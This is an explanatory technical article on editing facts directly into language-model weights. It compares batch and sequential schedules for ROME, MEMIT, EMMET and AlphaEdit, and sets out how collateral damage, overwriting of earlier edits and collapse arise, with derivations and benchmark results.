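# Batched and sequential weight edits in language models: how collateral damage spreads

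## Weight edits and the damage they can do

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The weights contain whatever factual knowledge the model has. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and more of it goes out of date. Retraining a model is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have developed ways to change some of the weights directly, for instance to correct the name of a president or remove a private address. An edit here means a change to the weights meant to alter one specified output, such as the answer to one factual question.

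Editing a model's weights can cause damage because the same weights also help compute many other outputs, which should stay the same. How much those outputs change depends on the editing method and the schedule, meaning whether an operator applies a thousand edits at once, one after another, or in several batches.

### A layer that works as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that combine two kinds of component. Attention components move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward components process one position at a time, and they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. The picture behind most editing methods comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who wrote the feed-forward layer as

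$$FF(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

Here x is the input vector, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a non-linear function. The layer takes the dot product of x with each row of K, which gives one coefficient per row, and f sets the negative coefficients to zero. The output is the sum of the rows of V, each weighted by its coefficient. Each row of K therefore acts as a key, and the matching row of V acts as the value stored under it.

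Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model to see whether they respond to anything intelligible, and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key, for example, responded to text ending in a range of times. But a layer's output is usually a blend of many values. A typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68 percent of cases the output's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value in the sum.

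Editing methods use a coarser version of this picture. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated only the second matrix, here called W, as the memory. The key k is the whole vector that enters W when the model processes a given subject, and the value is the resulting output, v = Wk. Each subject has one key, and the same W must map all the keys to their values.

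### One fact, from prompt to changed matrix

Suppose GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and we want it to answer "Paris" instead. Researchers often test edits with false facts because a model won't already give them as answers. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make this kind of edit.

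The researchers first used causal tracing to find a place to edit. They ran a prompt normally and recorded the model's internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded vector each time, to see which ones recovered the correct answer. Across 1,000 facts, an important group of these vectors was in the middle layers at the last token (word or word fragment) of the subject's name, where the feed-forward components contributed most of the effect. The researchers chose to edit layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

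ROME first computes the key by running the model on short random texts that all end in "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. It then freezes all weights and uses gradient descent to search for the value, a vector that makes the model continue with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that position. A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

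Last, ROME adds a rank-one matrix to W, meaning the product of a column vector and a row vector. A closed-form solution picks this matrix so that W returns exactly the new value for the Space Needle's key while changing its outputs for other keys as little as possible. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

Even an edit chosen to change the outputs for other keys as little as possible still changes some of them. It adds some of the new column to the output for any key that is not exactly perpendicular to the row vector. These changes are usually tiny for one edit, but they could add up over thousands of edits.

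It is doubtful that the tracing step finds the right place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits do not always work best in the layers that causal tracing marks as important. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, therefore tried the layers of Llama-3-8B one by one and got their best results in layer 1, close to the input. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained single components of three models on 1,000 facts and found that the models learned the facts almost perfectly with nearly any component. The choice of component had more effect on how well an edit carried over to new wordings and how much general ability the models kept.

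### The kinds of intervention

ROME is a locate-then-edit method that picks a layer thought to store the fact and solves for a weight change there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts in one update and spreads them over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). AlphaEdit, from 2025, adds a projection that keeps the weight change away from the directions used by a sample of existing keys.

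Hypernetwork editors train a separate, smaller network to produce the weight change. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. For a single example, the ordinary training gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. The hypernetwork turns this pair into a new pair, whose product is the update. MEND is the standard example. MALMEN, according to *EMSEdit* (2025), solves a least-squares problem to merge the updates for many edits into one, while RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits.

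Fine-tuning on edits uses ordinary gradient descent to train the model on the new answers, generally updating only one layer and sometimes limiting how much each weight can change. Training can be depth-first, continuing on each edit until the model produces the new answer before starting the next, or breadth-first, making repeated passes over the whole set.

Unlearning aims to stop a model from reproducing material that the operator supplies, such as a person's data or a copyrighted book. Training lowers the probability of that material, usually with a second loss term meant to preserve performance on other text. Success is harder to define than for a factual edit because there is often no single correct output afterwards.

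Add-on memories don't change the original weights. SERAC sends affected questions through a separate set of parameters, GRACE keeps a codebook of corrections beside the model, and WISE adds a side memory. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), retrieves the relevant edits when a question comes in. These designs avoid much of the damage but can be less effective. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, gave three models 1,000 edits each with GRACE. Locality on unrelated questions was perfect, but the models answered only about 2 percent of the edited questions correctly when generating answers freely.

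### Four schedules

A single edit changes an otherwise untouched model. The tester measures the result and restores the original weights before the next edit. A batch edit makes many edits in one weight update. A sequential edit changes a model that already contains earlier edits. Sequential-batched editing applies several batches in turn to the same model. The total number of edits is N = B × T, where B is the batch size and T is the number of updates (or rounds).

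Yoon and colleagues compared ways of writing 4,096 edits into Llama-3-8B. Three of their divisions show the range, from 1 × 4,096 through 4 × 1,024 to 4,096 × 1:

| Schedule | Updates (T) | Edits per update (B) | Total edits (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Sequential-batched | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Sequential | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

A method can apply 4,096 edits in one batch or in four rounds of 1,024. In a single batch, it solves for one weight change that fits all the edits. With four rounds, the second round starts from a matrix that the first has already changed. If the method edits several layers, the keys in the later layers have shifted too. Unless the method keeps some record of the first round's edits, the second calculation does nothing to preserve them.

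The 1,000 edits reported in a paper may have been made to 1,000 separate models, one edit each, and readers who miss this can misread the results. In the *Mirage* experiments, Yang and colleagues used ROME to correct Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had got wrong. With one edit per model, 58.5 percent of the answers were correct. After 1,000 sequential edits to the same model, 0.1 percent were correct.

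### How researchers test an edit

CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues released with ROME, holds 21,919 records, each of which asks for a false fact that should start out less likely than the true one. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The prompt to edit is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Two paraphrases come with it, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and so do ten prompts about other organisations that the dataset places in Ankara, among them AnadoluJet and the Turkish Historical Society. Three measures follow:

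- Edit success is the share of edits for which the new answer (Glasgow) becomes more probable than the old one (Ankara) on the original prompt. Other names for it are efficacy and reliability.
- Paraphrase success, or generalization, applies the same test to the paraphrases.
- Locality is the share of tested unrelated or neighbouring facts that stay unchanged, so here Ankara should still beat Glasgow for AnadoluJet. Papers also call it specificity or the neighbourhood score.

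ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset, and its facts are true in the version that Meng and colleagues used. In one sample record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer is 1958. The rewordings come from back-translation, according to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), and can be clumsy, as in "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" To test locality, the record includes a question on a random topic, here the date on which the Wave Hill walk-off ended. An edit usually counts as a success on ZsRE if the correct answer is the model's top choice, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than one old answer.

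The measured damage depends heavily on the choice of control questions. When Meng and colleagues applied plain fine-tuning to GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time, accuracy on ZsRE's random questions fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent, but locality on CounterFact's neighbours fell from 78.1 to 40.4 percent. Damage falls mostly on related subjects, which random questions rarely test.

Even good neighbours cover only a few facts, so researchers also measure general ability. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each token of ordinary text. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and higher is worse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed perplexity as a way to detect damage that takes little compute, and two of its single edits to GPT-2 XL show why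 testing locality alone is not enough. One edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Its locality score was perfect, but the model's perplexity rose above 6,000. Accuracy fell to 55 percent, barely above guessing, on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. The other edit moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto and failed its locality test outright, but that model had a perplexity of 68 and still scored 71 percent on PIQA.

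The slower check is a general benchmark. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25 percent. GLUE is a set of shorter language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether two sentences mean the same thing. All these scores depend on details of the test, and some common set-ups inflate the editor's scores by supplying parts of the correct answer during scoring.

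### Overwriting, collateral damage and collapse

Collateral damage is any change in facts, abilities or behaviour that the edits did not target. A small case is the model's output now placing AnadoluJet in Glasgow, and a broader one is a lower MMLU score. Overwriting is the narrower case in which later edits destroy earlier ones. It needs its own name because what is lost is something the operator wrote, and tests of what the model knew before editing cannot detect it. A tester has to repeat the questions about the earlier edits.

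Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B depth-first on 1,000 ZsRE edits in five groups of 200. After the last group was trained, its success rate was 96 percent, while the first group's had fallen to about half.

Overwriting and damage to general ability can also occur almost independently of each other. In the same study, a low-rank form of fine-tuning called AdaLoRA, run depth-first on Llama-3-8B, ended with only 3.8 percent of its edits in place. It kept 90.5 percent when run breadth-first, so the method was able to write them. Yet the depth-first model still averaged 44.8 on a set of general benchmarks that includes MMLU, down from 57.3 before editing. Mistral-7B kept every edit under a different fine-tuning method, FT-M, run breadth-first with one edit per gradient step, but its general score fell from 44.8 to 15.6. A single average for "editing performance" would hide both results,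 so *KLOD* (2026) lists retention, locality and capability as separate things to measure.

Collapse is the extreme form of damage, in which general ability drops so far that the model scores at chance or produces unusable text. (The term "model collapse" is also used for a different phenomenon, the decline of models trained on machine-generated text.) A collapsed model has normally lost its edits as well, since it can no longer answer anything. A single edit can cause collapse. Yang and colleagues, in the *Butterfly Effect* paper, used ROME to give GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model began to write gibberish. Collapse becomes common with long sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, describe it as a frequent outcome of sequential editing, especially for methods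 that modify the weights.

### Why edits arrive in sequence

The need for edits arises over time, as facts change, users report errors, and people ask for their data to be deleted. Most early tools were not built for this. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. MEMIT computes many edits together in one large batch. As late as January 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli observed in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that most earlier work had tested a single edit per model.

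In the MEMIT paper, a single MEMIT batch of 10,000 ZsRE facts written into GPT-J reached 96.7 percent edit success. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0 percent, below the unedited model's 26.4 percent. That comparison changes both the method and the schedule, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared batch and sequential editing on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact. Sequential MEMIT and sequential AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, on both edit success and a GLUE sentiment task, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

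Instead of editing in strict sequence, an operator can keep the original weights and every past request, and redo the whole set as one batch whenever a new request arrives. Liu and colleagues point out that the store of keys and values then grows with every edit, and the work grows with it. For fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues argue that retraining on the full set takes little enough work to be practical, and that where some delay is acceptable, requests can wait in a buffer until there are enough for a small batch. An operator who buffers requests can choose the batch size.

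## Writing many edits in one step

MEMIT, the best-known batch editor, turns each edit into a key and a target value. It then solves for one matrix that fits all the new pairs while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

### From a list of requests to one weight change

MEMIT chooses the target values first. For each request, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that, when added to the model's hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, makes the model give the new answer. The hidden state is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Meng and colleagues ran 25 steps of this search per edit on GPT-J. They put random text in front of each prompt so that the edit would work in more than one context, and they capped the vector's length at three-quarters of the original hidden state's length. Each search uses the unedited model and doesn't depend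 on the other requests, so the searches can run in parallel. Running 10,000 searches one at a time took about 6.5 hours, and the rest of the procedure took less than an hour.

The keys come from the same averaging over short random texts that ROME uses. With B edits, the keys form the columns of a matrix K and the target values form the columns of V. MEMIT then looks for the matrix W that minimises

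$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|W k_0 - W_0 k_0\|^2 + \|W K - V\|^2$$

where W₀ holds the original weights and k₀ is a key drawn from ordinary text. The first term grows when the outputs for ordinary keys change, and the second grows when the edits miss their targets. Writing W as W₀ + Δ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = (V - W_0 K)\,K^\top (\lambda C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

Here C₀ is the average of k₀k₀ᵀ over ordinary keys. The factor V − W₀K is the residual, the difference between what the layer should return for each edited subject and what it returns now.

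The formula represents the keys that a model learned in pretraining only through C₀, which records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys themselves, so Meng and colleagues estimated C₀ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The formula penalizes changes along heavily used directions, so the solution puts more of the update along directions that ordinary keys rarely use. This protects existing knowledge only as well as the sample represents it, and knowledge that depends on directions Wikipedia text seldom uses gets little protection.

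The constant λ sets the weight given to the preserved keys. A sum over n keys is n times their average, so the usual setting of λ = 15,000 weights them as if the layer had 15,000 old pairs to keep. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, locality and fluency improved steadily while edit success fell, and the combined score peaked at about λ = 10,000.

MEMIT edits six layers in GPT-J. The first supplies one-sixth of the required change, the second supplies one-fifth of what is left, and so on until the last supplies the remainder. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the keys and the change still required after editing each layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

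The order of the requests doesn't affect Δ, except through rounding. KKᵀ and (V − W₀K)Kᵀ are both sums with one term per edit. The target values don't depend on order either, since each search starts from the unedited model.

### Exact and approximate fits

MEMIT lets the new matrix miss its targets slightly if that spares the preserved keys. ROME doesn't. For one edit with key k and value v, the ROME update is

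$$\Delta = (v - W_0 k)\,\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}}{k^\top C_0^{-1} k}$$

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v − W₀k, so the edited layer returns v. There is no λ to tune because any rescaling of C₀ cancels out.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, pointed out that ROME and MEMIT have the same two goals, preserving old outputs and memorising new ones. ROME makes memorisation a strict constraint, and MEMIT makes it a penalty. The two methods also differed in batch size and in the number of layers they edited, which made them hard to compare, so the researchers extended ROME to batches. Their method, EMMET, requires every edit in the batch to hit its target exactly. Solving this with Lagrange multipliers gives

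$$\Delta = (V - W_0 K)\,(K^\top C_0^{-1} K)^{-1} K^\top C_0^{-1}$$

With a single edit, this is the ROME update. The matrix KᵀC₀⁻¹K has one row and one column per edit, and its entries measure how much each pair of keys overlaps once C₀ has discounted the common directions. The MEMIT update has an equivalent form:

$$\Delta = (V - W_0 K)\,(\lambda I + K^\top C_0^{-1} K)^{-1} K^\top C_0^{-1}$$

The two differ only in the λI term, so MEMIT becomes EMMET as λ shrinks to zero. In practice, EMMET isn't exact either. Gupta and colleagues found that the overlap matrix was often so close to singular that inverting it caused large numerical errors, so they stabilised it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry, which is equivalent to using a small λ.

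### What changes as the batch grows

One edit produces a rank-one update, and a batch of B edits produces an update of rank at most B. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix turns keys of 6,400 numbers into outputs of 1,600 numbers. A single edit leaves 6,399 of the 6,400 input directions unaffected. A batch of 1,600 or more can leave as few as 4,800 unaffected, so the update is more likely to change the output for an unrelated key.

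The dimension of the keys also limits how many edits can fit exactly. In GPT-2 XL, at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent, and beyond that number an exact solution exists only by chance. When Gupta and colleagues ran EMMET on that model with a batch of 10,000, they needed the 0.1 on the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, not just to reduce numerical errors.

If λ stays fixed, a larger batch also gives the new keys more influence relative to the preserved keys. At λ = 15,000, and with keys of similar length, 100 edits count for less than 1 percent as much as the preserved keys, while 10,000 edits count for two-thirds as much. An experiment that increases B without retuning λ therefore changes both the number of edits and their influence relative to the preserved keys.

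Finally, more edits mean more pairs of keys that can overlap. Take two edits whose keys have equal length and cosine c, both measured after rescaling by C₀. If the edits require unrelated changes of equal size and are fitted exactly, the average squared disturbance to preserved outputs is proportional to 2/(1 − c²). This is 2 when the keys are perpendicular and about 10.5 when c is 0.9, because the solver needs large weight changes to produce different outputs from nearly identical inputs. If both edits require the same change, the disturbance is proportional to 2/(1 + c), so overlap reduces it. MEMIT's λ limits the disturbance from pairs that overlap but require different changes by letting those edits miss their targets.

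Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured cross-terms of this kind for MEMIT batches in Llama-3.1-8B. They edited facts in English and computed how much of each edit's change reached the key for the same fact in another language, and how much unwanted change reached that key from other edits in the batch. In total, the unwanted terms were 4 to 5 times as large as the intended ones for German, and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu. These ratios are a weak guide to interference in an ordinary batch, because the totals include far more unwanted terms than intended ones and MEMIT worked poorly in this set-up even in English.

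### Damage from a single batch

In the MEMIT paper's largest tests, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. On GPT-J, 98.9 percent of the edits succeeded and locality fell from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. On GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, locality fell from 81.6 to 70.8 percent. Accuracy on the random questions in ZsRE again fell much less, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent after 10,000 edits to GPT-J.

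Training on all the edits together can still do serious damage. The same researchers fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on all 10,000 CounterFact edits, and 99.4 percent succeeded, but locality dropped to 46.9 percent. A measure of variety in the model's text fell from 622 to 294 because the model had begun to repeat itself. After MEMIT's batch edit, it was 620.

GPT-J may be unusually easy to edit in large batches. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to a single layer, it successfully wrote batches of up to 4,096 edits into GPT-J, but only up to 1,024 into GPT-2 XL and 256 into Llama-2-7B. Spreading larger batches over several layers helped on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not on Llama-2-7B.

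Yoon and colleagues edited one layer of Llama-3-8B with single batches of 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 edits. Nearly every score fell as the batches grew, with the neighbourhood score falling most and edit success least. Paraphrase success rose sharply between 16 and 64 edits before it declined, which the researchers did not explain. The pattern was much the same for MEMIT and EMMET. But the researchers tuned λ only at a batch size of 1,024, so in the batch of 4,096 the edits had four times as much weight relative to the preserved keys as they did during tuning. This could account for some of the last drop in the neighbourhood score, and a larger λ might have recovered part of it while lowering edit success somewhat.

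Batch edits can also harm a model's general abilities. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test this, in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used MEMIT or the hypernetwork editor MEND to write single batches of ZsRE edits into GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, then tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic word problems, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Performance fell in most cases as the batch grew, even though each model had received only one update. All three models are old, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in current models.

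In more recent tests, factual edits did less damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied single batches of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 requests to Llama-3-8B. Existing editors generally got worse as the batch grew, but at 1,000 CounterFact requests MEMIT still scored 97.7 percent on edit success, 89.2 percent on locality and 83.5 percent on paraphrases.

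A harder test of locality is whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged. If an edit changes LeBron James's current team, for example, the team that drafted him should stay the same. Huang and colleagues wrote 839 requests from RippleEdits, a dataset built around such tests, into Llama-3-8B in one MEMIT batch. Edit success was 94.5 percent, but the two scores for preserving related facts were only 41.2 and 35.4 percent. Batch size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, since MEMIT did only slightly better on the same requests in batches of ten.

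The choice of target values matters more here. Huang and colleagues optimised the values for related edits together rather than separately, with a larger penalty on changes to subjects whose keys were close to those of facts to preserve. When they passed these values to the same MEMIT solver, the two scores rose to 65.4 and 55.1 percent, and edit success rose slightly. Their method also skips edits whose planned values fail a check, which may account for part of the gain. Still, a good deal of the damage in the ordinary MEMIT batch came from the target values rather than from how the solver fitted them.

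#### Does an exact fit do less harm?

Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT and EMMET degraded Llama-2-7B almost identically when they wrote five separate batches of 256 edits with each method and tested the results on four GLUE tasks. They had suspected that MEMIT's approximate fit might cause the degradation, and hoped that EMMET's exact fit would do less damage. The two methods' editing scores were also very similar across three models at batch sizes up to 10,000. The researchers attribute the similarity to each key being only an average over random contexts, which leaves little to gain from fitting it precisely.

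The equations suggest a simpler reason. If the preservation weight multiplies C₀ in EMMET as it does in MEMIT, then EMMET with 0.1 on its diagonal is MEMIT with one-tenth of the weight, and the experiment compared two settings of one method. This would also explain why, in their results, both methods reach the same peak score but EMMET needs a larger preservation weight to get there.

A wider range of settings does change the damage. Yoon and colleagues varied the constants for a batch of 1,024 edits to Llama-3-8B, with these results in percent:

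| Setting | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, constant at 0 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 53.5 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT, λ = 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| MEMIT, λ = 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 |

(Their table also lists λ = 1 and λ = 10, but those rows repeat the paper's single-edit scores digit for digit and look like a copying error.)

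EMMET scored about the same as MEMIT with a low λ, as the equations predict. Raising λ to 50,000 improved the neighbourhood score by 20 points. Edit success also rose, perhaps because the smaller weight change disrupted later layers less. Although this result covers only one batch size on one layer of one model, it is fairly strong evidence that an exact fit can do more harm than an approximate one, and that a test at nearby settings can miss the difference.

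### Requests that a batch cannot combine

A layer returns one output for each key, so a batch can't satisfy two requests that give the same key different values. The obvious case is a contradiction, as when one request changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and another changes it to soccer. The least-squares solution fits the output to the average of the two target vectors, which may produce neither answer. Meng and colleagues removed such conflicts from CounterFact before editing. When requests are applied in sequence, the newer one can replace the older.

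The same problem affects requests that are consistent with each other. A MEMIT key depends on the subject and any text before it, so "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" share a key but need different values. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) built two datasets that differed only in their subjects. In one, every edit had a different subject, and in the other, every edit was about John Smith. With the shared subject, MEMIT's edit success dropped sharply at a batch size of 2 and was below 50 percent at 10. With 100 edits, it was 27 percent on GPT-J and 38 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 100 and 99 percent for distinct subjects. Locality was 98 percent or more, but only because most of the edits had failed.

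Dong and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which doesn't use fixed keys. Its success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was similar on both datasets (67 and 73 percent), which suggests that the shared key is the cause. To fix this, they search for a single value vector that makes the model give all the new answers about a subject. With 100 edits to John Smith, all stored in that one vector, this raised success to 51 percent on GPT-J and 71 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

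A batch can include only requests that have already arrived, because K and V must be complete before the solver runs. When a new request arrives, an operator can redo the whole set and reuse the saved target values, which avoids repeating the slowest part of the work. Otherwise the new request becomes a sequential edit.

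## Writing edits one after another

When a second request arrives after an operator has edited a model, the simplest response is to apply the same formula again, starting from the edited matrix. For edit number t, with key k_t and target value v_t, the update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top(\lambda C_0 + k_t k_t^\top)^{-1}$$

where W_{t−1} already contains the first t − 1 edits. This rule is history-agnostic. The matrix in the last brackets has a term for ordinary keys (C₀) and a term for the new key, but none for the keys of earlier edits, which get only the protection that C₀ happens to give them.

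A little algebra shows how far a new edit disturbs an old one. The second edit changes the layer's output for the first key by

$$(v_2 - W_1k_2)\,\frac{k_2^\top C_0^{-1}k_1}{\lambda + k_2^\top C_0^{-1}k_2}$$

The fraction is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after rescaling by C₀. Otherwise, the disturbance grows with the overlap between the keys and with the size of the second edit's residual.

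### Two edits worked by hand

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so that W is a pair of numbers. Let W₀ = (0, 0), C₀ be the identity matrix, and λ = 1. The two keys are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which each have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.8 between them. Both targets are 1. Because C₀ is the identity, the squared length of the total weight change (the squared drift) equals the average squared disturbance to ordinary outputs.

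A joint batch gives W = (0.643, 0.214), with a squared drift of 0.459. The output for both keys is 0.643 rather than 1 because λ = 1 makes preservation count as much as one edit.

In sequence, the first edit moves the weights to (0.5, 0). The output for the second key is then 0.4, which leaves a residual of 0.6, and the second edit adds 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6). The weights end at (0.74, 0.18). In the opposite order, they end at (0.70, 0.30). The squared drift is 0.58 in both orders, about a quarter more than with the batch. The edits still reinforce each other here, since in the first order the second edit raises the output for the first key from 0.5 to 0.74.

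If the second target is changed to −1, the batch edit returns 0.167 for the first key and −0.167 for the second, a compromise with the right sign on both. In sequence, the second edit starts with a residual of −1.4 and moves the weights to (−0.06, −0.42). The first key now returns −0.06, so the second edit has overwritten the first. However, the squared drift is smaller for the sequence, at 0.18, than for the batch, at 0.278.

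The example proves that order can matter and that a small weight change doesn't guarantee that earlier edits survive. It doesn't show how often real edits interfere with each other, because pairs of facts may rarely have keys this close, and λ = 1 gives the preserved knowledge far less weight than MEMIT's usual 15,000. Two edits are also too few to show whether damage keeps growing, and a single layer with one output can't collapse the way a language model does.

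### AlphaEdit

A history-regularised rule adds the keys from earlier edits to the matrix that the formula inverts, which penalises changes to the outputs for those keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule and also restricts every update to directions in which ordinary keys have very small components.

AlphaEdit first collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions along which these keys have large components. AlphaEdit discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01 and builds a projection matrix P from the rest. Multiplying a weight change Δ by P, a step called null-space projection, removes the part that acts on the discarded directions, so ΔPK₀ is close to zero. P doesn't depend on the edits, so AlphaEdit computes it once.

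The editor then no longer needs MEMIT's preservation term. For a new batch with keys K and targets V, and with the keys of all earlier edits in K_p, it minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K - V\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The first term fits the new edits, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P = (V - WK)\,K^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

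Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Edit success was 98.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT, a difference they attributed to AlphaEdit's projection. But AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits by including their keys when it computes each update, so the comparison isolates the projection's effect only if the MEMIT baseline included those keys too. Their formula for sequential MEMIT does include them, although other researchers usually treat plain MEMIT as ignoring earlier edits.

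In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the projection without the edit history, K_p. They gave Llama-3 a sequence of CounterFact edits in which only the latest had to be retained, so leaving out K_p did not make the task unfair. The model collapsed, with its score on a sentiment task falling from 0.831 to zero and its MMLU score from 0.562 to 0.014. Given a prompt about the scholar Karl Lachmann, it produced a string of brackets and place names.

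They trace the collapse to the K₀ terms that AlphaEdit drops from its equation by treating PK₀ as zero. The product is only close to zero, so each projected update still slightly changes the outputs for ordinary keys, and these changes add up. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the missing terms back, the two scores returned to 0.846 and 0.548. One of the restored terms pulls the outputs for ordinary keys back towards their original values at every step, so it reverses earlier changes as well as limiting new ones. This is good evidence that projection alone can't keep a long sequence of edits stable, but it doesn't show whether projection adds anything once the earlier keys are in the formula.

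### How a sequence can reproduce the batch

Statisticians and engineers have long used recursive least squares to update a regression as new data arrive, without solving it again from the beginning. The same method works for edits. Let D_t = W_t − W₀ be the total change after t edits, and let r_i = v_i − W₀k_i be the residual of edit i on the original weights. Let

$$S_t = \lambda C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^\top$$

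The batch formula says that the joint solution for the first t edits satisfies

$$D_tS_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_ik_i^\top$$

The right-hand side gains one term with each edit, so D_tS_t = D_{t−1}S_{t−1} + r_tk_tᵀ. The matrix also gains one term, so S_{t−1} = S_t − k_tk_tᵀ. Substituting this and multiplying by the inverse of S_t gives

$$D_t = D_{t-1} + (r_t - D_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top S_t^{-1}$$

This rule is batch-equivalent. If D_{t−1} is the joint solution for the first t − 1 edits, then D_t is the joint solution for the first t edits, regardless of their order. The expression in brackets equals v_t − W_{t−1}k_t, the residual measured on the current weights.

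In the two-edit example, the first edit again gives (0.5, 0) and leaves a residual of 0.6. But S₂ now contains both keys, and k₂ᵀS₂⁻¹ is (0.238, 0.357). The second edit adds 0.6 times this vector and reaches (0.643, 0.214), which matches the batch answer. With the second target at −1, the same calculation gives (0.167, −0.5), which also matches the batch answer, and the first edit survives.

The derivation also holds when each k_t is a matrix holding a batch of keys. With fixed keys and targets, 4,096 edits therefore produce the same weights whether they are made in one round, four rounds of 1,024, or 4,096 rounds of one. The Woodbury identity, a formula for updating the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change, reduces the computation in each round. With it, the new inverse of S can be computed from the old one by solving a system with only as many equations as the round has edits.

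Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that the steps of AlphaEdit's published update sum exactly to the solution AlphaEdit would give if it received all the edits at once. The proof extends to MEMIT if the earlier keys are included. The projection's leaks therefore do little harm in AlphaEdit itself, because their total is only the leak of one joint update.

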